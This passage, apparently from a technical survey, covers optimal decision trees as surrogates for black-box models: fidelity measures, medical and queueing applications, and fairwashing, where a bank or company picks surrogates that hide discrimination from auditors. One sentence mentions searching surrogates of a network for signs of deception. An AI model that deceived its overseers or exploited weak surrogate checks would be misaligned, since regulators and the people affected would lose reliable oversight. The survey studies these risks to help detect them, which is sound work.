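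Experiments support these arguments only indirectly. The solver works the same way whether the labels are observed outcomes or a model's predictions, so optimal trees may gain about as much in fidelity as they gained in accuracy on van der Linden and colleagues' 109 datasets (1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over greedy trees with the same depth limit). The gain could also be larger or smaller, because a neural network's outputs may form different patterns from the outcomes it learned to predict. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) says that exact algorithms, including that of Bertsimas and Dunn, make trees more useful as surrogates, but only in passing, in a review of earlier work. TREPAN's results were measured on surrogates, but TREPAN is a greedy method, so they support using extra labels rather than optimal search.

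### Trees that match the model exactly

Even an optimal tree can be a poor copy of a black-box model if a few leaves are not enough to reproduce the model's decisions. For example, suppose a forest has 11 tiny trees, each of which tests a different yes-or-no feature and votes for class 1 if the answer is yes. The forest predicts whichever class gets more votes. A single tree that always agrees with the forest needs 924 leaves, because a path can end only after six answers are the same. If all combinations of answers are equally common, the best tree of depth 3 tests any three of the features, predicts class 1 if at least two answers are yes, and agrees with the forest on only 69% of cases.

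Vidal and Schiffer (2020) published an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as a forest on every possible input. The 2026 survey calls such trees faithful surrogates, to distinguish them from trees that agree with the model only on a finite set of cases. Finding faithful surrogates is NP-hard, and *PACE* (2026) notes that the exact tree may still be large in practice. The survey describes compromises, such as requiring exact agreement only in regions where real cases occur.

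### Fidelity and accuracy together

A surrogate with high fidelity may be more or less accurate than the model it copies. Suppose a black-box model is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and a tree agrees with it on 920. They disagree on 80 cases. If the model was right on all of these, the tree adds 80 errors to the model's 100 and its accuracy is 82%. If the model was wrong on all of them and the tree is right, the tree corrects 80 errors and its accuracy is 98%. With two classes, a black-box accuracy of A and a fidelity of F, the general rule is

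|A + F − 1| ≤ accuracy of the tree ≤ 1 − |A − F|

An analyst who has the true classes should report the tree's accuracy as well as its fidelity. Together with the model's own accuracy, these figures show how often the tree was right when the two disagreed. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease test, the tree and the network disagreed on 59 cases in every 1,000, and the tree made 27 more errors, so it must have been wrong on 43 of the 59 and right on the other 16. In their promoter test, the two disagreed on 143 cases in every 1,000, and the tree was right on about 56 of them. There the tree matched the true classes (87.6%) more often than it matched the network (85.7%), so a surrogate's high accuracy is not evidence that it describes its model well.

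### Models that rarely give one of their answers

A tree can easily achieve high overall fidelity when the black-box model nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a fraud detector flags 50 of 1,000 transactions. A tree with no splits that never flags anything agrees with the detector on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, but it doesn't show what makes the detector flag a transaction. *DeforestVis* (2023) uses overall fidelity but acknowledges that such measures can fall short on unbalanced data.

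Calculating fidelity separately for each class that the black-box model assigns solves this problem. The table compares the tree that never flags a transaction with one that flags 90.

| | Never flags | Flags 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both tree and model | 0 | 40 |
| Flagged by the model only | 50 | 10 |
| Flagged by the tree only | 0 | 50 |
| Overall fidelity | 95% | 94% |
| Fidelity where the model flags | 0% | 80% |
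| Fidelity where the model doesn't flag | 100% | 94.7% |

The useless tree has the higher overall fidelity, but per-class fidelity shows why that is misleading. *ReasonX* (2026) also gives each leaf of a surrogate tree its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the black-box model assigns the leaf's class to a case that ends there. The detector flags only 40 of the 90 transactions that the second tree flags, so the tree's flagging leaves have an average fidelity of 44%. A reader who took those leaves as the detector's rules for fraud would be wrong more than half the time.

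Another check is to compare the tree with a constant prediction. Burger defines a skill score for this purpose, which for yes-or-no outputs comes to

1 − (the tree's disagreements ÷ the constant's disagreements)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a tree that only matches the constant, such as the tree that never flags, scores 0. The tree that flags 90 scores even lower, at 1 − 60/50 = −0.2, because the formula still weights every disagreement equally. Readers can use the skill score to see when a fidelity of 95% is unremarkable, but they still need the figures for each class.

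An optimal search makes this problem worse if the analyst doesn't change the objective. Of these two trees, a solver that minimises disagreements will choose the one that never flags and prove that it has fewer disagreements. The analyst can instead weight the classes. If each disagreement on a transaction the detector flags counts 19 times as much as any other (950 ÷ 50), the weighted total is 950 for the tree that never flags and 10 × 19 + 50 = 240 for the other. STreeD and some other solvers accept such weights. Cross-validation should then use the same weights, since otherwise it may choose the tree with no splits.

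Rare classes also need larger test sets. An overall fidelity of 92% on 1,000 transactions has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, but a fidelity of 80% on the 50 flagged transactions has a standard error of 5.7. Reducing the second error to 2 points takes 400 flagged transactions, or about 8,000 transactions in all. If the bank keeps its old records, the analyst only has to run the detector on more of them.

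### Where the disagreements fall

Per-class figures can still hide large differences between groups of people. A tree with 96% fidelity for 900 applicants from one group and 56% for 100 from another has an overall fidelity of 92%. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant gaps in fidelity between groups for both local and global surrogates. The gaps were generally largest on a dataset with five racial groups. Including more cases of the rarer class in the data left gaps of a similar size, so the analyst has to check fidelity for each group directly.

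Disagreements also tend to be concentrated near the black-box model's decision boundary. Burger fitted local surrogates (logistic regressions, not trees) around 50 points where a neural network was almost undecided. The average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 for test inputs close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so the overall average mostly reflected inputs far from that point.

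Craven found a similar pattern with a global tree. A network controlled the elevators in a simulated building, and a tree with four splits agreed with 89% to 92% of its decisions to stop at a floor or continue. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions almost equally, so the tree's different choice probably made little difference to passengers. In loan decisions, however, applicants near the boundary may be the most likely to ask for an explanation, and a tree with high overall fidelity may be least reliable for them.

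## Optimal trees fitted to the output of other models

*Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning* (Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou, 2025) trained neural networks to choose treatments for patients and, in one case, prices for shoppers. It then trained OCTs, called Mirrored OCTs, to reproduce the networks' choices. The paper reported the trees' fidelity only for the training cases, although fidelity on new cases is easy to measure.

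### Trees that mirror a treatment network

Medical records show only what happened under the treatment a patient received, so Bertsimas and colleagues first used other models, such as random forests, to estimate each patient's outcome under every treatment. A network then learned to pick treatments with good estimated outcomes.

They randomly split each dataset in half five times, using one half for training and the other for testing, and trained five networks on each split. The table gives the average training fidelity and the estimated improvement on the test half over the treatments patients actually received.

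| Decision | Cases | Training fidelity | Improvement with network | Improvement with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two heart valves to implant | 2,127 | 75.7% | 32.2% | 34.5% |
| Whether to operate on an injured liver | 722 | 84.1% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| How to treat an injured spleen | 35,954 | 92.0% | 20.5% | 15.7% |
| Whether to block the aorta with a balloon to stop bleeding | 9,998 | 96.9% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
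| Which diabetes drugs to prescribe | 58,200 | 91.5% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| What to charge for strawberries | 97,295 | 98.0% | 110.9% | 110.2% |

(For strawberries, the improvement is in revenue. The figures for valves and livers come from the versions that used doctors' notes as well as tabular data.)

The published trees have a maximum depth of 7, which allows up to 128 leaves, and the paper doesn't explain this choice. It also doesn't compare them with greedy trees trained on the same labels, so the results can't show whether optimal search made the trees more faithful.

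Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that interpretability reduces performance only slightly, because the trees' improvement on the four purely tabular datasets was on average 1.38 points below the networks'. Nearly all of that difference comes from the spleen data, where the tree's improvement was almost a quarter smaller than the network's.

The valve and liver trees had better estimated outcomes than the networks they were fitted to. Better outcomes don't make the trees good descriptions of the networks, and the valve trees' outputs differed from those of their networks for about a quarter of the training patients.

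The liver trees used an average of 76% of the two available treatments, which means that 12 of the 25 trees recommended the same treatment for everyone. These 12 trees can't show how a network distinguishes between patients, but they are included in the average fidelity of 84%.

A similar doubt applies to the published spleen tree, which never recommends removing the spleen. Perhaps the network it was fitted to never recommended removal either, since the networks used an average of only 2.4 of the three treatments. Or the network may have recommended removal for a few patients whom the tree put in leaves where most patients had a different recommendation. Reporting fidelity separately for each treatment would have shown which explanation is correct.

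### What the mirrored trees revealed

A doctor could check paths in the diabetes tree. For example, it recommends metformin alone for a patient with an average HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) below 8.582, at least four visits, and a past HbA1c below 9.15. The strawberry tree uses only three prices, and tends to assign low prices to lower-income households and high prices to financially secure ones. A shop might want to know this before using its pricing model.

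The trees that used doctors' notes are harder to read. A language model turned each patient's notes into 768 numbers, which Bertsimas and colleagues compressed to 32. The valve tree splits on age, two measures of how the new valve fits, and one of these 32 numbers. The liver tree splits on two of them. A threshold on one of these numbers has no clinical meaning, so a doctor has no basis for disputing it.

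A tree that explains a text classifier needs features that people can read, as do other kinds of surrogate. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, imitate language models with a surrogate built on prototype sentences, which readers can understand directly. *LAMP* (2025) takes its features from the language model's explanations and fits a linear surrogate to the model's decisions on similar inputs. Neither uses a tree, but a tree could split on either kind of feature.

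### Learning from estimated outcomes directly

A tree can also learn treatment choices without a network to copy. Maxime Amram, Jack Dunn and Ying Daisy Zhuo introduced Optimal Policy Trees for this purpose in 2022. If Γ_it is the estimated outcome of patient i under treatment t, and lower is better, the tree minimises

Γ_1,τ(1) + Γ_2,τ(2) + … + Γ_n,τ(n)

where τ(i) is the treatment that the tree assigns to patient i.

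A mirrored tree counts every disagreement with the network equally, while a policy tree accounts for how much each choice changes the estimated risk. Suppose a network recommends surgery for 60 patients, whose estimated risk it would lower by 0.1 points each, and advises against it for 40 patients, whose estimated risk it would raise by 5 points each. If the tree can have only one leaf, the mirrored tree recommends surgery for everyone, because this agrees with the network for 60 of the 100 patients. The policy tree recommends surgery for no one, because this adds a total of 6 points of estimated risk compared with following the network, while surgery for everyone would add 200.

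The estimates themselves need care, because doctors don't assign treatments at random. For most of their datasets, Bertsimas and colleagues used a method called doubly robust estimation. It starts from a predicted outcome ŷ and, for the treatment the patient actually received, changes it to

ŷ + (y − ŷ) ÷ p

where y is the real outcome and p the estimated probability that the patient would receive that treatment. If a model predicts a 20% risk of death for a patient who died after a treatment with p = 0.25, the entry is 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.4. This is impossible as a probability, but such corrections can remove bias when averaged over many patients. The improvements in the table above are therefore estimates that depend on other models, not outcomes that anyone observed.

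Bertsimas and colleagues also trained policy trees on the four tabular datasets. The mirrored trees did better on diabetes (3.9% against 1.7%) and strawberries (110.2% against 106.6%). As with TREPAN, a tree sometimes does better when fitted to a network's outputs than to the network's training data. The policy trees were slightly ahead on spleens (16.4% against 15.7%) and on the aortic balloon (10.8% against 10.2%), but these gaps are much smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

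The policy tree for the balloon splits only on blood pressure and pulse. The mirrored tree also uses a coma score and whether air has collected around the lung, and Bertsimas and colleagues think this may be closer to real practice. The network may rely on these extra features, but the estimated outcomes provide no evidence that using them helps patients.

### An optimizer as the black box

Bertsimas and Stellato (2018), in *The Voice of Optimization*, fitted trees to the solutions of an optimization program. Many organisations solve the same problem repeatedly with new figures, such as each month's demand. The solver returns the best plan without showing how it depends on those figures, and a tree can show this.

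The tree predicts a strategy, which consists of the constraints that hold with equality at the optimum and the values of any whole-number variables. Given the strategy, the rest of the solution is much easier to compute. If the constraints are linear and the cost is linear or quadratic, this only requires solving a system of linear equations. Predicting the plan itself would be difficult, since it may contain thousands of numbers and a small error could break a constraint.

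In one example, a shop plans its orders over 30 periods. Each unit costs 2 to order and 1 per period to store, each missing unit costs 3 per period, and the shop can order at most 3 units at a time. In all the best strategies, the shop orders nothing at first and then orders exactly what customers demand. The tree picks the strategy from the demand and the starting stock, and it was right in every test. A manager could understand this rule and apply it without the solver.

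Bertsimas and Stellato report accuracies of 90% to 100% on several realistic problems. OCT-H was somewhat weaker than neural networks but often competitive. When a tree chose the wrong strategy, the resulting plan was usually only slightly worse than the best one or broke the constraints only slightly.

A tree can't predict a strategy that never occurred in its training data, so Bertsimas and Stellato also estimate how often new strategies will appear. They use the Good–Turing estimator, whose basic form is the share of training samples with a strategy that occurred only once. If 12 of 1,000 samples have such a strategy, about 1.2% of future problems should need a strategy that wasn't in the training data. The same estimate would suit a surrogate for a classifier with many rare classes.

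Some related work uses trees as approximations that people don't need to read. *Global Optimization via Optimal Decision Trees* (2022), for example, uses OCT-H to approximate complicated constraints so that a solver can handle them.

### Queueing networks

Bertsimas and Kim (2023), in *Optimal Control of Multiclass Fluid Queueing Networks*, proved that a hyperplane tree can represent the controller's decisions exactly, which is an unusual advantage. In their problem, several servers process several classes of jobs, and finished jobs may move to another server as a new class. Waiting jobs cost money. The controller decides which class each server should work on, given the amount of each class waiting. To simplify the problem, the model treats jobs as a continuously flowing fluid.

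The proof shows that the boundaries between decisions are flat:

1. Each server works on the class with the lowest priority index, or idles if every index is positive.
2. For a given order in which the classes run out, each index is a linear function of the times at which they do so.
3. Those times are linear functions of the amounts now waiting.
4. A server switches classes where two indices are equal, which is a linear equation in the amounts waiting, and therefore a hyperplane.

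A small tree may not be able to reproduce a given classifier. *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* notes, citing a 2019 book by Bertsimas and Dunn, that hyperplane trees can reproduce several types of neural network exactly. This result doesn't guarantee that the trees will be small enough to read.

Few surrogates can be checked against a known answer, but Bertsimas and Kim first tried a two-server network for which the best rule was already known. Class 1 becomes class 3 at the second server, and the first server should work on class 1 when the amount of class 1 is more than 6 times the amount of class 3. OCT-H put the boundary at 5.93 times the amount of class 3, plus 0.01.

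They then tested seven larger networks, with 3 to 33 servers and three times as many classes. For each network, they trained one tree for each of three regions, defined by which classes were empty. They trained each tree on solutions for 10,000 starting states and used grid search to choose a maximum depth of 3, 5 or 10. All 21 trees matched the solver on 100% of 2,000 new states. Training took from 23 minutes to about two days. The trained trees produced answers 125 to 6,014 times faster than the solver.

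Some splits were hard to read even when agreement was perfect. A tree for 7 servers and 21 classes has four splits, one of which uses a weighted sum of 16 amounts. When Bertsimas and Kim limited each split to a quarter of the classes, the tree needed only two splits, one on two amounts and the other on five, and was still 99.8% accurate.

Both trees gave the same decision in every leaf except for whether server 2 should process class 4 or idle. Class 4 jobs later become class 7 jobs at another server, so if many class 7 jobs are already waiting there, sending more may not help. Bertsimas and Kim used the tree to find this plausible reason for idling, which is surprising because it seems wasteful. They also acknowledge that some splits have no simple interpretation.

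Limiting the features reduced accuracy more on larger networks, to 94% with 33 servers. That figure is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the accuracy of always predicting the most common decision.

The trees' performance also depends on the accuracy of the service rates used in training. On a network with two servers and four classes, the average cost of the tree's decisions was only 0.09% above the optimum. When service times were up to 10% longer than expected, the average excess rose to 8.1%, and the worst was 34.8%. A tree trained on solutions that allowed for uncertain service times reduced these figures to 4.1% and 17.5%.

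### Restless bandits

*Optimal Control of Fluid Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Bertsimas, Kim and Niño-Mora, 2025) applied the same idea to problems where only some of several projects can be worked on at a time, and the others keep changing in the meantime. These problems are called restless bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. For example, a health agency may be able to intervene in only 3 of 10 populations at a time while infections spread in all of them.

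Here the boundaries between decisions can be curved, so Bertsimas and colleagues added transformed features such as 1 ÷ (x + c), where x is the state of a project and c depends on how that state changes. A boundary that is flat in the extended features can be curved in the original ones. The trees can then match the solutions more closely, but a weighted sum of such terms is harder to understand than a sum of the original measurements.

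The tests covered machine maintenance, epidemic control and fisheries management, with 5 or 10 projects each. The training data came from 3,000 starting states per problem, and the maximum tree depth was 5, 10 or 15. The trees agreed with the source algorithm on 98% to 100% of 1,000 new data points. In a further 100 test runs per problem, following the tree gave a result at most 1.8% worse than the algorithm's. The trees were about 48,000 to 26 million times faster than the algorithm.

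Two of the trees had the same fidelity, agreeing with the algorithm 98% of the time, but the largest loss was 1.8% for the one that scheduled the maintenance of 10 machines and practically zero for the one that managed 5 fish populations. As in Craven's elevator example, some disagreements probably occur where the choice makes little difference.

The source algorithm in this study finds solutions that satisfy necessary conditions for an optimum, but these don't guarantee optimality, and the tree would copy any mistakes. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) avoids this problem by searching for a good control tree without imitating another algorithm. The program tries each tree on the system itself, such as a simulated pendulum, and keeps the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps.

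The program can skip running many trees. Suppose a tree tests whether an angle is at least 1, and during its run every angle that passes the test is 3 or more. Raising the threshold to 2 wouldn't change any decision, so the run would be identical. For the starting states tested, the final tree is optimal among trees with the thresholds considered. It shows how to control the pendulum, but it doesn't describe any other controller's decisions.

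Neither the queueing study nor the bandit study compared OCT-H with a greedy tree in its main experiments. The OCT-H trees' high fidelity shows that hyperplane trees suit these problems, but a greedy method with hyperplane splits might have done as well. For the queueing trees with no errors, proving optimality could show only that no smaller tree does as well.

### Explaining one decision at a time

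*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares greedy and non-greedy surrogates for local explanations. It replaces LIME's linear model with a tree-like neural network and adjusts all the network's parts together by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. This training isn't greedy, but it also isn't OCT or a search that certifies optimality.

The paper measures fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the black-box model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. On a diabetes dataset, R² was 0.920 for the neural tree, 0.886 for the linear model and 0.562 for a greedy tree. Joint training may not be the only cause of the large gain over the greedy tree, because a neural tree is also a different kind of model. The small lead over the linear model is consistent with the earlier point that a boundary is often nearly straight within a small region.

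Aldinucci (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposes explaining a random forest by selecting one shallow tree from it for each case, rather than fitting a new tree. The selected tree is part of the model, but it casts only one of the forest's votes.

### What each study measured

The applications differ in whether they tested a tree as a copy of its source, as a way of making decisions, or both.

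| Trees fitted to | Agreement with the source | Quality of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment networks (Mirrored OCTs) | 76–98%, on training cases only | Estimated outcomes |
| An optimizer's strategies | 90–100% | Extra cost and broken constraints |
| Queueing solutions | 100% on new states (94–100% with fewer features per split) | Extra cost, on two small networks |
| Restless-bandit solutions | 98–100% on new states | Loss compared with the source |
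| Local model outputs (neural trees) | R² of 0.920 on diabetes data | Not the aim |
| Estimated outcomes (Optimal Policy Trees) | No model to copy | Estimated outcomes |
| Runs of a black-box system | No model to copy | Steps to the goal |

The highest agreement comes from the control problems, where the source follows mathematical rules and the researchers could choose splits or features to match. This agreement is weak evidence that a small tree could follow an arbitrary neural network equally well. The Mirrored OCTs are a closer test, but their fidelity on new patients is unknown.

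None of the studies of treatments, queues or bandits tested whether the trees helped anyone other than the researchers understand the models they were fitted to. Bertsimas and his coauthors interpreted the trees themselves, using expert knowledge of the problems. Piltaver and colleagues tested how well people understood trees they read, but those trees were not fitted to another model. A direct test would be to have doctors predict the treatment network's choices for new patients, and compare those who had studied the tree with those who had not.

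## What a surrogate tree shows about the model it explains

When a surrogate tree has high fidelity, people who use it as an explanation usually treat its splits as the model's reasons. *ReasonX* acknowledges that reasoning about a model through a surrogate tree assumes high fidelity, but the inference needs more than that:

1. The tree and the model agreed on most of the test cases.
2. The cases to be explained resemble the test cases, so the two will agree on most of those as well.
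3. They agree on the particular case in question.
4. Two classifiers that agree on such cases rely on the same features in the same way.
5. The tree's path therefore gives the model's reasons.

Fidelity measures how well the first premise holds. The second depends on where the test cases came from, and anyone who can run both classifiers can check the third. The fourth is the weak one, because a program that minimises disagreements between the tree and the model uses no information about how the model reaches its answers.

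Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that the fourth premise can fail even when fidelity is perfect. In their example, two features, x1 and x2, always have the same value. The model predicts class 1 when x2 is at least 0, and the explanation predicts class 1 when x1 is at least 0. Their predictions always match, but the explanation uses a feature that the model doesn't. An optimal search doesn't help, because splits on x1 and x2 both have zero disagreements with the model, so the solver could certify either as optimal.

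If a surrogate tree splits on a feature that is merely correlated with the one the model uses, the tree and the model agree only while that correlation holds. Suppose a hospital's model flags infections using a blood test, and the analyst gives the tree only features that patients can observe, such as fever. If fever matches the blood test in 95% of patients, a split on fever has a fidelity of 95%. If the hospital then starts giving new patients a drug that lowers fever, and the match falls to 60%, fidelity also falls to 60%, although neither the model nor the tree has changed.

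The analyst could have found the problem earlier by changing the fever entry in real records, leaving the blood test alone and running the model again. The model's outputs would all have stayed the same. Some altered records may be medically impossible, which weakens this test, but unlike fidelity, it shows which inputs affect the model's output.

### Three explanations of one bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether explanations like this mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail and asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not previous jail terms or missed court dates. They fitted three sets of if-then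 rules to its predictions and showed each student either one of these sets or the model itself.

| What the student saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

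Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten per row, so the percentages are rough. Still, the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The instructions had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people ask questions about the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races. When six other students could explore several explanations this way, only one trusted the model.

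### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that separate explanations of a model, such as surrogate trees, "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a person who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation in any case.

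Rudin adds that an explanation can also make the opposite error to the one in the bail experiment, where the explanations hid the model's use of race. It can use a feature that the model doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features like age and criminal history. These are correlated with race, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't.

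Bertsimas and Kim's queueing trees matched the solver in every test, and Vidal and Schiffer's trees match a forest on every possible input, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. Rudin could answer that when a tree matches the original model, people should use the tree and discard the original, which is reasonable if the tree is small enough to read.

The 10% problem is also less serious for someone who can run both classifiers. A loan officer can see when the tree and the model disagree about an applicant and withhold the explanation. This doesn't help when they agree for different reasons.

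Explanations can be useful without being faithful in Rudin's sense. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. She says that even a separate explanation would have exposed this. An analyst can use a surrogate's splits to decide which features to test, then change those features and rerun the model. Rudin proposes calling such explanations "summaries of predictions", which accurately describes a surrogate tree.

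### How a bank can hide a rule

Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, show how a surrogate tree can fail to reveal discrimination. They imagine a bank that lends to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month and never to ogres. A regulator asks for a CART tree of limited depth, fitted to the bank's decisions.

Two trees reproduce these decisions perfectly. One splits on species first and the other on salary first. If a share p_e of the sample are elves, a share p_s have high salaries, and the two are independent, then

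(Gini after splitting on species) − (Gini after splitting on salary) = 2 × p_e × p_s × (p_e − p_s)

CART therefore splits first on whichever favourable value is rarer. In a sample of ten with six elves and five high earners, the impurity is 0.30 after a split on species and 0.24 after a split on salary, so CART splits on salary first. A bank that chooses the sample can push species further down the tree by including more elves.

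When a loan requires the favourable value of every feature, CART still tests the rarest favourable value first and the most common last, even with more features. Even if the regulator chooses the sample, the bank can keep species at the bottom of the tree by adjusting its other requirements. With k independent features, including species, and a share x of ogres, it can do this while approving almost (1 − x)^k of applicants, or about 34% with three features and 30% ogres.

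The depth limit can then remove species from the tree. Suppose 70% of applicants are elves and the rest are ogres, 60% have permanent jobs and 50% have high salaries, all independently, and the bank lends only to elves with a permanent job and a high salary. CART's tree of depth 2 tests salary and then job, and predicts a loan for the 30% of applicants who pass both tests. It is wrong only about the ogres among them, who are 9% of all applicants, so its fidelity is 91% even though it doesn't show that the bank rejects every ogre.

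An optimal search would also leave out species. Leaving out job instead gives a fidelity of 86%, and leaving out salary gives 79%. The solver would prove that no tree of depth 2 copies the bank's decisions better than the one without species. At depth 3 the optimal tree includes species, but the three features can appear in any order, so the position of species in the tree doesn't indicate how important it is.

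Wilhelm and Zweig also consider a bank that discriminates less blatantly. It lends to everyone with a high salary, to no one with a low salary, and only to elves with a medium one. If there are equal numbers of elves and ogres, species doesn't appear at the root unless more than half of all applicants have medium salaries. The bank could therefore deny half of all ogres loans that it gives to elves with the same salary, without species appearing at the root.

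These results assume simple approval rules, independent features and a greedy tree, and they cover only what a reader can learn from the tree. As Wilhelm and Zweig point out, a regulator can expose the first bank by calculating the share of each group that gets loans. In the three-feature example, checking fidelity by group would also work, since fidelity is 100% for elves and 70% for ogres. For the less blatant bank, the regulator could change the species on each application and run the model again. Any decision that changes depends on species, wherever species appears in the tree.

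### Many trees with similar fidelity

A company can also search directly for a readable surrogate that is fairer than the model it really uses, and *Fairwashing* (2019) described how it might show such a surrogate to an auditor. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how much fidelity is lost this way. They searched for the surrogate with the highest fidelity among those whose unfairness stayed below a limit. One of their measures of unfairness was the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

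Logistic regression surrogates, which are weighted sums rather than trees, could be at least 50% less unfair than the model and still have fidelities above 92% on census data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on COMPAS data and 90% on credit-card defaults. The credit-card result is less worrying because the models' own unfairness gaps were at most about four percentage points, which left little unfairness for a surrogate to hide. The models' gaps were largest on the COMPAS data, where the fidelity threshold was lowest.

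The surrogates had similar fidelity for people outside the group they were fitted to, so testing them on new cases would not reveal the manipulation. An auditor with access to the model's predictions can measure such gaps without a surrogate. Aïvodji and colleagues also suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, the company could have chosen a surrogate that looks much fairer than others. For small trees, the programs that list a Rashomon set could generate these surrogates.

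The same model can yield different surrogate trees even when no one is trying to mislead. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) fitted surrogate trees of depth 6 to pairs of models, both separately and jointly. Joint training made the two trees share splits where possible, so that a reader could compare them. Fidelity usually differed by less than two percentage points between the two methods, but the splits changed. In a diabetes example, the separate trees first split on glucose at 133.5 and 129.5, while both joint trees first split on it at 127.5. A reader shouldn't treat any of these numbers as the threshold at which a model's prediction changes.

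Listing all the good surrogate trees is more honest than showing only one. If some trees use feature x1 and others use x2, the analyst knows to test which feature the model depends on.

### Unfamiliar cases

The second premise fails when new cases differ from the test cases, as they did after the hospital introduced its drug. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found this problem when comparing neural networks with versions that simplified parts of their internal calculations. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, such as code in programming languages absent from training. They often did worse than the originals there, so they understated how well the originals handled unfamiliar data.

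Although these simplified versions were not trees, a surrogate tree faces the same risk because it learns only from the cases the analyst supplies. Monitoring for this takes little extra work, since the model already classifies every new case. The organisation can run the tree on the same cases and watch for a fall in agreement.

### What an optimal search can repair

An optimal surrogate tree disagrees with the model on as few cases as a tree of its size can. It can also avoid a false explanation that a greedy tree would give. For example, if a model classifies the 80 cases from the earlier sections using only x1 and x2, a greedy surrogate of depth 2 splits first on x3, while the optimal one doesn't use x3 at all.

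Haldar and colleagues' separate trees agreed with a random forest on only 56% of cases in a three-class dataset on eye movements. Their trees were trained greedily, so it isn't clear whether another tree of depth 6 could agree with the forest more often. A tree proven optimal would settle this for the thresholds considered.

No search can make up for unsuitable features. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, illustrate this with a classifier that assigns class 1 to every point inside a circle:

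- If the splits can test only a point's height, no tree can separate points at the same height, however deep it is.
- If the splits can be any straight lines, a deep enough tree can match the circle as closely as desired. But the depth needed grows without limit as the cases crowd closer to the circle's edge.
- If no cases fall in a narrow band just outside the circle, a polygon fits inside the band. A tree of one fixed depth then matches the classifier exactly, however the cases are distributed.

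Bressan and colleagues prove that exactly one of these three situations holds for any classifier and any sufficiently simple family of splits. If trees built from a family of splits can reach any required accuracy within a depth that depends only on that accuracy, then a single fixed depth is enough for every accuracy. The tree may still be too deep for a person to read, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

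Finding an optimal tree also doesn't reveal how the model computes its answers. Even a tree that matches the model on every input shows only which answers the model gives, since two programs can compute the same answers in different ways. (Proving such a match is hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard.) How the model works may not matter to a loan applicant, who often just wants to know which inputs would change the decision.

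The difference between a surrogate and the original network matters more when the goal is to find a hidden process inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, gives the example of searching a simpler surrogate for signs of deception. Finding none shows only that the surrogate has none. The survey recommends testing whether the surrogate's parts correspond to causes inside the original.

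*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind for networks that make predictions from tables. The test disables everything in the network except the components specified in a proposed rule. If the rule no longer matches the network's answers, the network was relying on something else. This test can't be applied to a surrogate tree trained only on outputs, because the tree doesn't include any claims about internal components.

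### Using the tree in place of the model

If the tree makes the decisions itself, the path each input takes through it is the reason for the decision, and fidelity to another model no longer matters. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes 8,922 simple models trained to imitate a network that assigns medical codes. It suggests that experts might prefer to use such a model instead of the network if it performs well enough.

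Replacing the model with the tree is more attractive when fidelity is high. By the rule given earlier, if the model is 90% accurate and the fidelity is 98%, the tree is at least 88% accurate. Anyone who considers this tree faithful enough to explain the model would therefore lose at most two percentage points of accuracy by using the tree instead.

But those two points may be the model's whole advantage over simpler models. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates had high fidelity but reproduced none of that advantage, and several predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. TREPAN's trees, by contrast, did better when trained on a network's answers than on the original labels, so an analyst who wants to replace the model should try both kinds of labels and compare accuracy.

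Rudin argues that the loss is often negligible when the data consist of meaningful measurements. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS, which finds optimal lists of rules, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years in only three situations:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

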